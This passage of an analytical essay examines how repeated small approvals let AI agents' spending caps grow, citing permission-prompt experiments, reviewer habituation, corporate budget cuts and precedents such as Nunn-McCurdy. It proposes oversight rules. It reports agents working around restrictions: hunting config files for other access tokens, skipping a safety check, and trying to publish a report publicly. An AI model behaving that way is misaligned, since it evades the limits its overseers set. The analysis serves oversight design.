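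Market exposure can also grow without anyone trading, whereas an agent's spending rises only when the agent does something that costs money. Much of Credit Suisse's risk came from rising share prices, which enlarged Archegos's positions. But bank limits, unlike spending caps, are at least meant to estimate possible losses directly.

The traders had personal reasons to take risks or hide losses, such as pay, reputation and fear of dismissal. An AI agent doesn't receive a bonus and may have no comparable motive, although it could still push for more resources to finish its task. According to Hansard, the Board of Banking Supervision could not establish even Leeson's motives. An agent's budget request does not necessarily conceal anything like his secret account.

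At Credit Suisse, the motives of the people giving approval mattered at least as much as those of the client, Archegos. They worried that a firm demand for more protection would drive Archegos to another bank, and they faced no similar pressure to make one. An approver of agent budgets can face the same imbalance even if the agent has no motives of its own, because the employees who depend on its work will press for approval.

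## How do people approve AI agents' requests in practice?

Investigators could reconstruct what the banks' staff had approved, often to the day, but no comparable record seems to exist for AI agents' budgets. A brief search of research and news up to early December 2026 found no controlled study in which people decided on a series of budget increases for an agent, though one may exist.

The closest experiments test agents rather than the people who approve their requests. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) randomly varied whether a cap on a coding agent was enforced and whether the agent was told about it, to measure the effect on how often it solved its task and how much it spent. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave three models small, medium and large budgets for 72 questions that they could answer from cheap sources. The largest budget was more than five times the smallest, and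 average spending rose to between 1.6 and 2.6 times its original level, but the models didn't make better choices about what to buy. Google's Gemini bought unnecessary in-depth research for 1.4 percent of the questions on the smallest budget and 19.4 percent on the largest. An agent that spends more when its budget grows may therefore not have needed the increase. But all three models left about half or more of the largest budget unspent, so the worked case may exaggerate by assuming that agents always use up their cap.

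Most of the evidence about approvers comes from coding agents that ask for permission to run a command or carry out a plan.

### One dangerous command

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people handle these prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no effect.)

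Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, in which another model reviews each action. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers caught six commands that the check missed, and 110 got past both. If a person and the check had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 89.6 percent, barely more than the check alone.

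The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Careful readers may have worked through fewer prompts, and most of the people who reached 50 may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group.

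There are other reasons for caution. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code and had little to lose, though knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check as the default.

The 89 percent figure means little without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed about nine of 52 real cases (17 percent) in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, but with so few cases, the true rate could be quite different.

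Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because it would be correct if 97 percent of the commands were harmless and users refused only the harmful ones. The experiment is better evidence because it shows what people do with a command they should refuse. Anthropic had earlier reported an approval rate of 93 percent, but the two figures may not count the same prompts, so the difference doesn't show that people became more lenient.

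Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose which method to use, and may have based that choice on how risky their work was.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, fewer than half of survey respondents (47.7 percent) believed that they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

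### A prompt or a plan?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. How far these figures apply to budgets depends on whether approvers treat a request for an increase more like a permission prompt or more like a plan.

A plan describes the work in terms the user understands, while it is still easy to change. The user usually has an opinion about it, and if they reject it, the agent can propose another. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way, often with a line of code whose effects are hard to judge, and refusing it holds up the task.

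By these criteria, most requests for a larger budget look more like prompts. GitHub's message about a session limit appears mid-task and gives no reason for needing more. The weekly request in the worked case has one line of explanation, and refusing it leaves work unfinished. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do. A budget request has the same weakness, because it shows an amount of money but not what the agents could do with it.

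The interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* were more willing to grant permission when an action matched what they had asked the agent to do. A request for money to finish an assigned task nearly always meets that condition, even if the larger budget is dangerous. Anyone who read the planted commands could see that they were dangerous, but a request to go from $2,000 to $2,200 might not look dangerous even to a careful reader.

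But a weekly request should tire the approver less than frequent prompts do. Anthropic's testers got worse over dozens of prompts in a single session, while the approver in the worked case makes one decision a week and has time to think about it. Fatigue is more likely to be a problem for a manager who handles requests from 100 teams, or for a programmer whose agent keeps hitting a low session limit.

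A company can make a request for a larger budget more like a plan by asking what the agents will do with the money and what could go wrong. People might then refuse more often, but a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. Users may reject plans mostly because the agent has misunderstood the task.

If these refusals came at random, they would slow the cap's growth but not stop it. In the worked case, an approver who refused 3 percent of the weekly raises would let the cap reach about $117,000 in a year. An approver who refused 39 percent, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse plans, would let it reach about $21,000.

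### Permissions that outlast the decision

Many users avoid the prompts by giving the agent standing permission. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python that can run any code, so in practice they allow almost anything. 62 percent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

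Clicking "don't ask again" is closer to a ratchet than the 97 percent approval rate is, because it also approves commands the person hasn't seen yet. Someone who approves a single command still has to decide on the next one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. Permanent budget increases and scripts that automatically approve any request below some threshold have the same problem.

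*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of things that went wrong with AI agents. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Because the reports include only failures, they can't show how often standing permissions cause trouble.

Anthropic doesn't report how often people delete such rules. If many do, the growing share could hide a lot of tightening of permissions. Anthropic's automated check ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, but it leaves the settings file unchanged, so those rules apply again as soon as the user switches the check off.

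### What changes with experience

An approver who becomes more lenient over the months may be drifting, or may have learned what needs attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has evidence for both. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

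According to the drift interpretation, each harmless session makes the next approval seem less necessary, until people stop requiring it. Anthropic itself says the gradual increase suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". But it favors the interpretation that experienced users have shifted their attention to where it is more useful, from checking every small action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If they had simply stopped caring, we would expect them to have interrupted less.

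The reasons for the interruptions make them weaker evidence of safety than they first appear. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), while 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People were evidently checking whether the work was going well, but someone can do that attentively and still miss a security flaw. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

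The rise in automatic approval could also have causes other than normalization of deviance. Claude Code asked for approval of everything by default, so some users may only have needed time to find the setting they wanted. The study also compares people at different levels of experience. It covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

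More trust may also have been justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Autonomy also didn't rise steadily. The longest turns (the top 0.1 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that new users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the decline.

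*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows individual reviewers over time, which makes it closer to the worked case. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. It rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. About half of the reviewers became more lenient and 28 percent became stricter.

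In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. That argument isn't conclusive, since better code also needs fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. They found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, but each reviewer's experience grew over time, so the two are hard to separate.

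Even at the end, these reviewers approved less than half of the submissions. They had code to read and could ask for changes, and many of them presumably had to keep working with the code they approved. Budget approvers have much less to look at, so Anthropic's more hopeful reading applies to them only if they also watch what the agents do after a budget increase. Someone who sees a form once a week and never opens the logs has no opportunity to interrupt the agents.

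### Companies that cut their limits

News reports from 2026 contain plenty of evidence that companies' AI budgets can shrink as well as grow. Early in the year, some large companies encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes leaderboards that ranked staff by the tokens they used. According to *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), employees at Meta competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. By the summer, many companies were cutting back.

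Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that it then limited employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a report that ServiceNow, a business software company, also spent its annual budget for Anthropic's tools in the first few months of the year. These overruns don't show that anyone's standards had slipped. Willison (2026) argues that Uber's overrun was unsurprising, because the company would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

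The software company Atlassian had no limit on its employees' AI use, and its monthly AI bill rose from about $5 million in August 2025 to more than $15 million in May 2026, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *特斯拉设AI支出上限，企业开始收紧员工AI使用成本* (2026). The company then ended unlimited use. Tesla capped AI spending at $200 a week per employee on July 6, and anyone who wants more needs a manager's approval, according to The News International's *Tesla puts $200 weekly limit on AI spending for employees* (2026). Some Tesla engineers had been spending several thousand dollars a week.

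*Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that in October Apple lowered the daily AI spending limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 and was planning to go as low as $100 for some teams. *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) adds that Apple planned a limit of $25 a day for some other teams, with senior leaders deciding on requests for more. Tilo also reports that Microsoft cut its spending on Claude by more than a third from a projected $1 billion a year.

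Some reported cuts were less strict than they sounded. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported that the consulting firm had set a monthly limit far below the $1,000 that some employees were spending. But Accenture denied that this was a firm limit, according to *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026). The company paid $29 centrally, and employees could charge more to a project's budget if they got authorization.

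Increases attracted less attention, but they happened too. Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies, most of which had hard caps. An aerospace and defense manufacturer had introduced a limit of $250 a month, which some heavy users reached in four days. At first they couldn't ask for more, but now they can. A travel company gives most employees $200 a month, can raise this to tens of thousands of dollars depending on seniority and role, and expects to increase its budgets soon. (Huang and colleagues' firm sells forecasts of AI spending, and they argue that reports of a retreat are overblown.)

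At many of these companies, most employees stayed well below their cap. Salesforce set monthly budgets of $100 to $1,000 for sales, customer success and services staff, and a pilot team spent less than its allowance, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026). Requests for larger budgets therefore probably come from a small group of heavy users, which the team in the worked case resembles.

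The cuts show that AI budgets can come down, sometimes within months. But companies made them because of cost, and none appears to have cut a limit because its agents could do too much damage. In the Financial Times' *'We created a monster'*, Uber's chief operating officer calls its spending "harder to justify" because he can't easily connect it to more useful features for customers. Cost also leads to cuts only once somebody notices the bill, and Atlassian's had tripled by then. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, engineers at two companies said that spending on tokens had risen about tenfold in six months before their leaders raised concerns at company meetings.

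A tenfold rise in six months is about 9 percent a week, so the 10 percent in the worked case is plausible. If the company reacted after the same tenfold growth, the agents' cap would be about $10,000 a week. It might well react later, since $10,000 a week is easy to overlook in a company that spends millions a month on AI.

Most of these companies also had no individual caps before 2026, so the spending grew without anyone approving a series of increases. The situation in the worked case arose only with the new rules at Tesla, Apple and Uber, where managers consider exceptions case by case. None of the reports gives the number of increase requests or the share that managers granted. The reports may also make cuts seem more common than they are, because a famous company cutting its AI budget is more likely to make the news than a manager approving another 10 percent.

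### When an agent is the approver

Companies could hand the approvals to another agent, which doesn't get tired. One small trial with real money, *Project Vend*, suggests that this wouldn't necessarily make approvals stricter. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. At first the shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. In the second phase, they put another agent in charge as chief executive. It refused more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to be financially lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many, or about 89 percent of the total. These requests were for favors to customers, though, and not for larger budgets.

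The automated check in Claude Code was far stricter than people about dangerous commands. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger and misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. An approver who accepts a $2,200 budget because a $2,000 budget was fine makes much the same mistake.

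Anthropic deliberately hides Claude's explanations from the check so that Claude's arguments can't lead to a bad decision. When the company tried including Claude's messages and the results of its actions, the check did worse on a test set of cases in which Claude had overstepped. This is a reason to be wary of a budget process in which one agent writes the justification and another judges it.

### When the answer is no

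After a refusal, an agent can still look for another way to finish the job. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

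The company's posts on the automated check describe similar behavior. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have been meant for a different task. Another failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. In a third case, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website, but the automated check stopped it.

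None of these examples involved a spending cap, but an agent that ran out of money could similarly use another team's access key, if it found one, to keep working on that team's budget. The approver would see a refused request and an unchanged cap while the agent's total spending continued to rise.

People already work around caps in more innocent ways. Huang and colleagues found employees who drafted their ideas in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which didn't count towards their budget, before spending metered tokens on Claude or Codex. Uber's $1,500 limit applies separately to each coding tool, so an employee who reaches it in Claude Code is allowed to switch to Cursor and spend another $1,500 without asking anyone.

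## Which rules keep small increases from adding up?

When a manager approves another 10 percent, or an employee who has reached one limit switches to a tool with its own limit, total spending grows without anyone deciding how large it should be. Several rules would force someone to decide. Nobody seems to have tested them on agents' budgets, so most of the evidence comes from weapons programs, government debt, airport security and software experiments.

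### A full review at twice the baseline

Total growth since the baseline triggers a cumulative review, however small the latest raise is. Suppose the company in the worked case requires one for any request that would take the cap above twice the baseline. The approver can grant the first seven raises, which bring the cap to $1,949. The eighth would bring it to $2,144, so it goes to a full review, which reassesses how much damage the agents could do in a bad week.

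A rule that limits growth from a baseline fails if the baseline can move, as the US Congress found. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, the Department of Defense must notify Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapons program grows too far beyond its baseline. Until 2006, the threshold was 15 percent above the current baseline. According to the Department of Defense, programs could avoid reporting a breach by adopting a new baseline shortly before they reached 15 percent. Congress therefore added a second threshold in 2006, set at 30 percent above the original baseline. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Schwartz and O'Connor, 2016) reports that 11 more programs were in breach as a result.

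If the company in the worked case reset its baseline after every 10 percent raise, its measured growth would never reach 15 percent. Measured from the original $1,000, the total increase would pass 30 percent with the third raise and 50 percent with the fifth. Under the American law, a program whose cost has grown 50 percent from its original baseline ends unless the secretary of defense certifies in writing that, among other things, it is essential to national security and its new cost estimate is reasonable.

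Even so, cancellations are rare. In July 2024 the Pentagon certified Sentinel, its new nuclear missile, although the estimated cost had risen by 81 percent, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%*. The Pentagon did withdraw the program's earlier approval and its baselines as a result of the review, according to *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO.

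These reviews can also be slow. Schwartz and O'Connor count up to 255 days between a manager's first report of a serious breach and the certification. If weekly raises continued during a review that long, the agents' cap would grow about thirtyfold, so it has to stay fixed until the reviewers decide.

People also work around thresholds. One Marine Corps helicopter program reportedly cut a planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a breach. Someone could similarly split a team of agents into two, each with a new baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports that breaches fell from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years starting in 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade starting in 2012. But Schwartz and O'Connor note that few analysts credit the act for the slower growth in costs. The precedent is good evidence that comparing costs with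 the original baseline reveals growth that a moving baseline would hide, but only weak evidence that revealing the growth stops it.

The company also has to decide whether a review resets the baseline. If the baseline stays at $1,000, every later request needs a full review, for a total of 45 in the first year. If the approved cap becomes the new baseline, the company holds only six full reviews that year, but if all six end in approval, the cap still reaches $142,000. Holding a review each time the cap doubles gives people six chances to stop the increases, but it doesn't set a maximum.

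### Raises that run out

A raise can also have an end date, after which the cap falls back unless someone justifies the extra money again. This keeps raises from accumulating, because nobody has to ask for a cut. If every raise in the worked case expired at the end of each 13-week quarter, the cap would peak at about $3,100 and return to $1,000.

If each raise lapsed separately, 13 weeks after its approval, the cap would keep climbing by about 4 percent a week in the long run, because each new raise would be larger than the one that lapsed. If each lapsed after four weeks instead, the cap would level off at about $1,670. Expiry also achieves little if approvers accept "same as last quarter" as a reason for renewal. The main drawback is that useful work may stop because somebody forgot to renew, so the team needs a warning a week or two before the expiry date.

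Cybersecurity agencies recommend something similar for agents' permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1. The agencies say that AI agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and should need approval to delegate work unless there are "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". They warn that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an approval that no longer makes sense. In one scenario, a company reviews a purchasing agent's broad access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then approve payments.

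The agencies also recommend limiting agents' use of resources, regularly auditing changes in privileges, and withdrawing autonomy after failures. They recommend that people, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. But the guidance has no rule about how much a limit may grow in total, so it wouldn't by itself stop a long series of approved increases.

Even a temporary increase can leave a limit higher if the rules don't set the level it returns to. Since 2013, Congress has suspended the legal limit on federal debt eight times. When a suspension ends, the limit rises to cover what the government borrowed in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025). When an agent's temporary budget increase ends, its budget should therefore return to the last reviewed baseline rather than to its recent spending.

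### A ceiling fixed in advance

Before it grants the first raise, the company could also set a maximum, say $5,000 a week, that the weekly approver can't exceed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six such ceilings, which the agent can't negotiate and which can only fall as it passes work to helpers. One covers computing cost. Others limit harm that a spending cap would miss, by restricting how far damage could spread, how many irreversible effects the agent may cause and how sensitive its data may be.

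A ceiling of this kind stops the increases completely as long as nobody raises it. The US debt limit shows how easily a ceiling can be raised. Congress has changed it 104 times since the end of the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* (2025). The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which argues for stabilizing the debt, reports that the limit has grown from just under $2 trillion to more than $41 trillion in 40 years. The foundation concludes that the limit has generally not restrained the debt effectively.

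The debt limit is weak because it applies too late. By the time the debt reaches it, Congress has already passed the tax and spending laws that require the borrowing. Refusing to raise the limit would leave those commitments in place and the government unable to pay for them. The U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit* warns that the resulting default would be catastrophic. The harm from more debt, by contrast, is gradual and uncertain.

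The most recent increase followed this pattern. Brookings' *What is the federal debt ceiling?* (2017, since updated) reports that federal borrowing reached its $36.1 trillion limit in January 2025. The Treasury kept paying the government's bills through accounting maneuvers called "extraordinary measures", and in May its secretary warned that the money would probably run out in August. Congress raised the limit by $5 trillion in July. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (2026) expects the government to need another increase in mid-to-late 2027.

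The comparison is somewhat unfair to Congress, because a growing economy can support more debt. Between 1946 and 1981, the debt rose in dollars but fell from 118 to 32 percent of the country's annual output. A company's cap may also need to grow with its business. Refusing a budget request usually leaves some work unfinished rather than causing a financial crisis, so a ceiling should be easier to defend at a company than in Congress.

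People will still raise the ceiling if they reach it in the middle of an important job. To prevent this, the software could refuse to start a task when the remaining money might not cover it, which would delay work without wasting any. The company should also name the people who may change the ceiling. In the worked case, these could be the heads of security and finance, acting together after a full review and never while a job is waiting. The manager whose bugs the agents fix shouldn't have a vote.

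### Reviewers who start from the total

All these rules depend on someone being willing to refuse an increase. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system can do alone, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. The same person often has to both use and supervise the agent, which produces more plans and reasoning than anyone can follow.

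They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired people approve requests that are confident and easy to skim. If a developer trains on those approvals as a sign of success, the next model may produce more such requests. An agent that writes its own budget justifications could learn which one-line reasons get approved, whether or not they are good.

Mitchell and colleagues propose dozens of remedies, several of which would suit a cumulative review. One is pre-commitment, in which people record their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation. The reviewer could receive the baseline, the agents' permissions, their logs and a sample of their work, but not the current cap, the requested amount or the earlier approvals. The reviewer would write down the cap they would choose. If they write $2,500 and the current cap is $12,000, the company has found a problem that the weekly forms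 would not show.

The independent reviewer does not see the earlier approvals, because a list of 25 approvals would mostly put pressure on them to agree. The weekly approver needs the earlier approvals to see the total, but the independent reviewer judges the total directly.

Other proposals are to rotate reviewers and to choose reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. Rotation brings in people who have no earlier decisions to defend. But rotation alone could make matters worse, because a newcomer who sees only the current cap may take it as normal. Reviewers also have to be independent in practice, unlike at Credit Suisse, where both groups of approvers wanted to keep the client. The main drawback is the time an outsider needs to understand what the agents do, perhaps a day or two.

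Mitchell and colleagues argue that rotation, role separation, audits and planted errors don't depend on the overseer's judgment in the moment, so they can keep working when that judgment fails. This is plausible, but their position paper doesn't test the measures. Support for pre-commitment comes mainly from research on anchoring and on people who receive advice from AI systems.

### Planted requests

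A company can test its approvers by occasionally sending them a fake request that they should refuse. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns right away whether they caught it. Screeners then see threats more often, which should help because people tend to miss things they rarely see. The tests also give each screener a score, and under European Union rules, many airports retrain screeners who score too low and let them return only after they pass a test.

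At the airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners caught 88 percent of the planted items on average. But 51 screeners also rated 600 of the test images, and 34 percent had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent when the software placed the item among loose objects in a tray and 8 percent when it placed the item in a bag. Some screeners may therefore catch the fakes because they look fake, so the hit rate may overstate how many real weapons they would find.

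A planted request for a larger budget could include a log of an agent trying to get around a permission, or a list of finished work that doesn't match the records. Approving the request would not change the budget. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was a one-time test of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could lead to a break, a rotation or retraining for the reviewer.

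Whoever writes such a request must include a reason for refusing it that a careful approver could find. This may be impossible with the short form in the worked case. If so, the company learns that the form is inadequate before it runs any tests. The tests should also include requests that look harmless but raise the cap past the threshold for a full review, because an approver who spots a suspicious log may still miss the gradual increase.

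One approver provides little data. If an approver gets one request a week and one in ten is a test, that makes about five tests a year. Even ten tests without a miss would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26 percent, so the company would have to combine the results of many approvers. It should also count the good requests that approvers refuse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results for other purposes, such as performance evaluations.

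### One pool for many agents

An individual cap does little if an agent can start ten helpers with caps of their own. A pooled cap sets a total that all of them share. *Agent Contracts* expresses this as a conservation law:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B,

where each c is the amount one agent uses and B is the total budget. An agent that starts a helper has to give up part of its own budget, and whatever the helper doesn't use can go back into the pool. In a test on 50 research topics with three agents each, *Agent Contracts* reports no case in which the agents' allocations added up to more than the total. One agent did use 56,000 tokens on an allocation of 40,000 before the software stopped it, because a program learns the exact cost of a model request only after it finishes.

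Software that enforces a shared budget is easy to get wrong. Suppose two agents share $10 and each tries to spend $8. If both check the balance before either has paid, both see enough money and together they spend $16. Khan found that a badly built shared counter let agents exceed their cap in all 30 runs, while three properly built designs never did. Eleven entries in Khan's catalog of budget problems involve several agents in this way.

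An early version of the software in *Concordat* (2026) accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving a helper a negative one. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a helper that takes so long that the controller assumes it has failed and returns its money to the pool. If the helper then finishes, the agents have spent the same money twice. The proposed solution is never to release money just because time has passed.

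A company can also pool budgets across teams to show combined growth that no single approver sees. But the pool only covers spending that goes through it, so teams could still get around it by using tools with separate limits. The pool's limit can also rise over time, like any other cap. And without individual caps inside the pool, one agent stuck in a loop could spend all of it.

An agent shouldn't be able to increase its helpers' budgets on its own authority. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, everything a helper spends also comes out of its parent's budget. The parent agent can't approve requests for review, which always go to the human in charge.

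### Automated reviewers

Most of the rules so far need no judgment to enforce. An ordinary program can compare a request with the baseline, apply an end date and reject any amount above a ceiling, as reliably on the fiftieth request as on the first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating such checks so that people can focus on decisions that need their attention.

A language model could go further and read the agents' logs, which few approvers have time to do. A model doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's automated check was far better than people at catching dangerous commands. The joint guidance recommends that a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and they want a human to approve as well when the stakes are high.

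The reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the agents. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula used earlier for groups of similar agents, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent reviewers, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

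Forecasting isn't the same as judging a budget, and GPT-4o is an old model. But newer models may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they are more accurate and when they come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A company should therefore choose a reviewer from a different developer than its agents, but it shouldn't assume that this makes the reviewer independent of them.

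An automated reviewer can also cause drift if it is allowed to approve raises. A script that grants every request below a threshold would approve the first seven raises in the worked case, just as a tired person would. It is safer if software can only refuse requests or pass them to a human, and only people can raise a cap.

### The price of a tight cap

One objection is that limits stop useful work and that people who find them annoying will switch them off. *Agent Contracts* provides some evidence for the first part. It tested a model on 50 logic puzzles under three allowances of time and reasoning. The model solved 86 percent with the most generous allowance and 70 percent with the tightest, under which about a quarter of its attempts ran out of time.

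In another of its experiments, two agents wrote and tested code for 70 problems. They solved 52.9 percent with a cap on tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and 60 percent with no token cap and up to six rounds. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. The capped agents used 90 percent fewer tokens, or about 6,500 per solved problem compared with 58,000. Whether the token savings justify the tighter limits depends on the value of the extra solutions. They probably don't if a programmer has to spend an afternoon on each unsolved problem.

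A hard limit can also block work that would have fit within it. To ensure that spending stays under the limit, Khan's software by default sets aside four to six times the actual cost of each request. A more exact estimate removes nearly all of this excess but adds one or two seconds to every request.

The second part of the objection is at least as serious, because many Claude Code users had turned off its permission prompts at some point. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance on AI. They doubt that people will adapt to supervising agents as they did to search engines, because users are expected to authorize an agent's actions while it is still working.

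These rules needn't make caps tight. A cumulative review doesn't affect the first seven raises, and most employees never come near their limits. The rules cause friction when the total has grown a lot, which is when a company should want some. For urgent cases, the company can allow an emergency raise that ends automatically after a few days and triggers a review. It can also prevent the people who run into the limit from turning it off, which is easier with a spending cap than with permission prompts on a programmer's own computer. But if the reviews take months, people will understandably find ways around them.

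### The worked case under all the rules

Suppose the company adopts the following rules before the first request:

- The approver may grant one raise of up to 10 percent a week.
- A request above twice the last reviewed baseline goes to an independent reviewer, who writes down a figure before seeing the current cap or the request.
- All raises lapse at the end of each quarter, and the cap returns to the last reviewed baseline.
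- Nobody may exceed $5,000 a week without the agreement of the heads of security and finance.
- Helper agents share the team's cap, and the team has no other account to draw on.
- A program enforces these limits, and about one request in ten is a test.

To see what the rules achieve when people are lenient, suppose the team asks for 10 percent more every week, the approver always says yes, and the reviewer lets the cap double each time. Only the heads of security and finance hold firm.

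| Weeks | Highest cap | What happens at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–8 | $1,949 | The next request would pass $2,000, so there is a full review, which sets a baseline of $2,000 |
| 9–13 | $2,928 | The raises lapse and the cap returns to $2,000 |
| 14–21 | $3,897 | The next request would pass $4,000, so there is a second review, which sets a baseline of $4,000 |
| 22–26 | $5,000 | The cap has reached the ceiling; the raises lapse and it returns to $4,000 |
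| 27–52 | $5,000 | The cap reaches the ceiling again in both remaining quarters |

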